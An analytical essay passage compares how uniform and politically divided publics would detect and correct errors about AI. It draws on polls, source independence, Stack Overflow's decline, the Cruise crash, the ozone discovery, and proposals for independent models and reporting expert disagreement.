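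People in other countries see AI differently. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, notes that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful. Wealth alone could explain that pattern, without any influence from chatbots. The contrast still gives people in each country a reason to ask what people elsewhere have noticed or missed.

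These comparisons depend on asking real people. Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, but Smith (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the models estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A society that relied on simulated answers could fail to notice when they differ from what people think.

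### What does agreement between the parties prove?

Suppose a source answers a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time, whichever answer is true, and you start with even odds that an AI system is dangerous. If one source calls it dangerous, the odds that it is become 3 to 1. Each further source that reaches the same answer independently multiplies the odds by 3, while a source that copies the first leaves them unchanged.

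| Sources calling the system dangerous | Chance it is dangerous, if all are independent | Chance, if the others copied the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 75% |
| 3 | 96% | 75% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 75% |

Agreement between Republicans and Democrats is therefore strong evidence only if they formed their views independently. Some of them probably did. A driver whose firm is testing self-driving lorries and a teacher whose pupils hand in chatbot essays have separate reasons to worry. But Quinnipiac carried out its September poll soon after prominent warnings about rogue AI agents, which millions of people in both parties had heard. Films are another shared source. A Minnesota truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders feared for his job, but also brought up *Terminator*, in which robots kill almost everyone. The film may have shaped many people's opinions without giving them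 any evidence.

Two people who agree independently can still be wrong, since they may misread different facts in the same direction. But when people have copied an error, asking more of them won't reveal it.

### Four errors in two kinds of public

In this comparison, a uniform public gets most of its information from a few similar models and trusts them. A divided public has two camps that use different sources and distrust each other's. The table shows the step at which each public would most likely fail to correct an error.

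| Error | Uniform public | Divided public |
|---|---|---|
| The shared models pass it on | Detection | Detection, if both camps' models share it |
| One political camp backs it | Action, if that camp holds power | Acceptance |
| Only a few specialists can see it | Hearing | Acceptance by the camp that didn't raise it |
| A public incident exposes it | Action, which may go too far | Acceptance of what caused it |

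A model's training text ends months before its release, so a model that answers without searching the web may underestimate what the newest AI can do. Every company's models have this problem, and it makes people complacent. The same models can also repeat claims that are needlessly alarming. Articles long cited an estimate that a ChatGPT question used about 3 watt-hours of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. In February 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a typical question used about 0.3 watt-hours.

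A uniform public would be slow to detect either mistake, because anyone who compared chatbots would get the same answer from each. Once someone found the mistake, though, a few companies could change what hundreds of millions of people hear within days, and most users would accept the new answer. Acting on the correction would be easy if it only meant dropping a mistaken objection to using AI, and harder if it required new laws. In a divided public, a conservative chatbot and a liberal one could disagree about abortion and still share an outdated picture of AI. If their errors differed, one camp might find the mistake first, but the other would be slower to hear about it and believe it.

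The journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) said that a planned Google data centre in Chile would use about a thousand times as much water as the people of the surrounding district, an error that suited critics of the AI industry. Andy Masley, a blogger who argues that such critics exaggerate AI's use of water, checked the arithmetic and traced the figure to a confusion of units. Hao looked into it and issued a correction. Someone with opposing views found the error, and Hao accepted the evidence, because both trusted the same arithmetic.

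Errors are harder to correct once a party has adopted them. Suppose one party decides AI is harmless and a serious danger emerges, or it decides AI will destroy all jobs and the evidence points the other way. In a divided public, its opponents would look for the flaw and publicize it in their own media. The party's supporters might never hear the rebuttal, or might dismiss it because of who made it, and a legislature in which both parties had to agree would do nothing. A uniform public would handle this better because the same chatbot would give supporters of both parties the same correction, much as Grok contradicted many conservatives about the shooting in Minneapolis. But if the party already held power, its leaders could keep acting on the false belief after many of their voters had abandoned it.

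The third kind of error is one that ordinary users can't see. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, discuss a possible example from an economic model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. When a programmer solves a problem and posts the answer, others can learn from it. If people get private answers from AI instead, the public stock of knowledge may slowly run down. In simplified form,

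next year's stock = (1 − share that goes out of date) × this year's stock + new contributions

Suppose that 5% of the stock of knowledge goes out of date each year and new contributions have been just enough to replace it. If contributions then fall permanently by a quarter, the stock will eventually shrink by 25%, but it will be only 1.3% smaller after one year, 6% after five and 10% after ten. Chatbots would keep giving good answers for most of that time.

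A fall of this size has already happened at Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found questions fell by about a quarter, relative to similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They add that programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats and company websites, so the knowledge may still exist there. They also criticize social media posts claiming that the economists had proved AI would destroy human knowledge. The collapse in the model occurs only if people sharply reduce their own efforts as AI gets better, and nobody has measured whether they do. So the specialists' warning might get too little attention in one place while being greatly exaggerated in another.

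Only a few people would detect such a problem in either kind of public. In a uniform public, they would struggle to be heard. Mihm warns that AI models have a built-in bias towards conventional wisdom. A divided public may listen to these few people sooner, because a party that finds their warning useful will repeat it, but the other party then has a reason to reject it. Specialists may still have time to avoid this partisan split over AI, since so many voters trust neither party on the subject. Even if people accepted the warning, paying programmers to share their answers would bring no visible benefit for years.

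The company responsible for an AI error often holds the first evidence of it, even when the error happens in public. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise did not at first tell regulators clearly about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and a year later the company admitted filing a false report.

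In a uniform public, nearly everyone would hear about an accident like this and accept that something had gone wrong. They might also overreact and ban all driverless cars, although one crash is little evidence of how often such cars crash. Waymo, a rival company, studied 56.7 million miles driven by its own cars and found that they had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. In a divided public, people would agree that a woman was hurt but not on why. One camp might blame the technology and the other the human driver, and each would be partly right. The two camps would then demand different remedies, which could delay a good rule as well as a bad one.

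### Convergence and its weak point

The strongest argument for convergence is that a warning can reach everyone in time to be useful. In May 1985, three British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone, the gas that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible. They acted before most people had noticed any harm, which they could hardly have done if half of them had thought the measurements were fake. Danger from advanced AI may leave governments less time to act. Americans already widely agree that AI companies should meet independent standards.

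But a shared source can spread false reassurance just as fast, and the ozone scientists didn't rely on one. Their readings came from an old instrument on the ground. A NASA satellite had also recorded low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors. If everyone had relied on the satellite, the discovery would probably have taken longer. Americans also agree less about what to do than their support for standards suggests. When Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

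Chatbots are also some way from reaching everyone. In the AP-NORC poll, 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot.

### Fragmentation and its weak point

The best argument for fragmentation is that some people won't share a mistake that everyone else makes. If people heard from every model and newspaper that AI was safe, a group that distrusted all of these sources might be the only one still looking for danger. If everyone else was alarmed, the same group might be the only one to keep using AI and find that it worked well. People can't choose such a group in advance because they don't know which of their own beliefs are false.

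A group outside the majority can still be wrong, and it may not be heard when it is right. A party that opposes whatever the other party says will sometimes be correct by accident, but nobody can tell from its opposition when that is. The reversal on AI since 2023 suggests that many partisans decide how worried to be partly by who is in power. Two such parties provide less independent judgement than two laboratories with different instruments. When outsiders do find an error, the distrust that kept them apart also keeps the majority from believing them.

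A better outsider would disagree about the conclusion but accept the same evidence, as Hao and Masley did. Four arrangements might produce more such people and systems.

### Adding independent sources

The most direct arrangement is to train some models separately, on different text, with different raters and by different methods. The formula for correlated errors gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If five models have a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the average of their estimates has 60% of the error variance of a single model. With a correlation of 0.1, the average has 28% of that variance. The less correlated models could therefore each have about twice the error variance of the more correlated ones and still give a slightly better average.

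Separate ownership is not enough to achieve this, because accurate models share errors even across companies, as Kim and colleagues found. Nobody knows how low the correlation between their errors could go, since all models learn partly from the same world. Switzerland offers evidence that a public body can at least try. In September 2025, two universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model whose training data and methods are open to inspection.

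Training a leading model takes more money and computing power than most public institutions have, and Apertus is weaker than the best commercial models. Different mistakes may not be enough reason for people to use a weaker model. Such a model would probably do more good as a check on the commercial ones. Journalists and regulators could ask both the same questions and investigate where the answers differ, though they would spend much of their time on the weaker model's own mistakes.

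A second arrangement relies on specialized local sources. A hospital's staff might record errors in medical AI, and a teachers' association might do the same for AI in schools. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, no single AI could fully replace such sources, but the model assumes that each source learns from the right experts. A hospital that has just bought an expensive AI system may not want to publish the system's failures, and a union that fears for its members' jobs may publish little besides AI's failures.

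Stack Overflow also shows how local sources can lose their contributors. A programmer who asks a chatbot saves time, but everyone else loses a public answer. Kallel and El Louadi recommend better ways of collecting knowledge that people have checked, rather than making AI deliberately less accurate, which they consider politically unrealistic. They also note that people may spend some of the time AI saves them on harder problems and share the solutions. Someone would probably have to pay for the remaining contributions, and whoever paid could influence what the source published.

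### Changing what one model tells people

A cheaper arrangement is for a shared model to report expert disagreement instead of blending it into one answer. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, put it at 0.38%. They had months to discuss the question and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but converged very little. A chatbot that averaged the two would report about 1.7%, which neither group believed, and would hide an eightfold difference. A user who saw both figures could ask why they differed. (AI has advanced so much since 2022 that the numbers themselves are out of date.)

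Admitting uncertainty seems to do little damage to trust. In experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that people trusted a number only slightly less when it came with a range. The bigger danger is false balance, in which a fringe view gets as much room as a well-supported one. Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, showed people how many experts took each side of various questions. Some participants also read a comment from an expert on each side. Where the experts largely agreed, these participants thought there was less agreement than the other participants did, although both groups had seen the same numbers. A chatbot should therefore say how many experts hold each view and on what evidence, and leave out any view that hardly any of them hold. That would leave its developer to decide who counts as an expert on AI, when many of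 those experts work for AI companies.

Limited personalization would let a chatbot vary how it explains something but not what it reports as fact. Gârbacea proposes a version in which the same safety limits apply to everyone and the rest adapts to the user. One method she describes splits the training reward into a part shared by all users and a part specific to each user. If accuracy belonged to the shared part, the model would get no reward for agreeing with a user's mistake.

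Some models already come close to this on certain subjects, as four of the models Timoneda tested did on climate change. Adapting the explanation may also help people accept a correction, as when Costello and colleagues' chatbot responded to the evidence each believer gave. A worried parent and an enthusiastic investor could get the same estimate of an AI system's error rate, with different examples of how an error would affect them.

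Most of the evidence that personalization improves answers comes from other kinds of tasks. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on a standard test called LaMP, whose tasks include tagging films and writing headlines in a person's style. It is also hard to keep facts separate from presentation, because a chatbot can slant an answer just by choosing which true statement comes first, as the Princeton study of ChatGPT accounts suggests. Outside researchers could check for this slant by sending the same questions about AI from accounts with opposite political histories. That would reveal differences between users, but not a false claim that the developer had included in the facts given to everyone.
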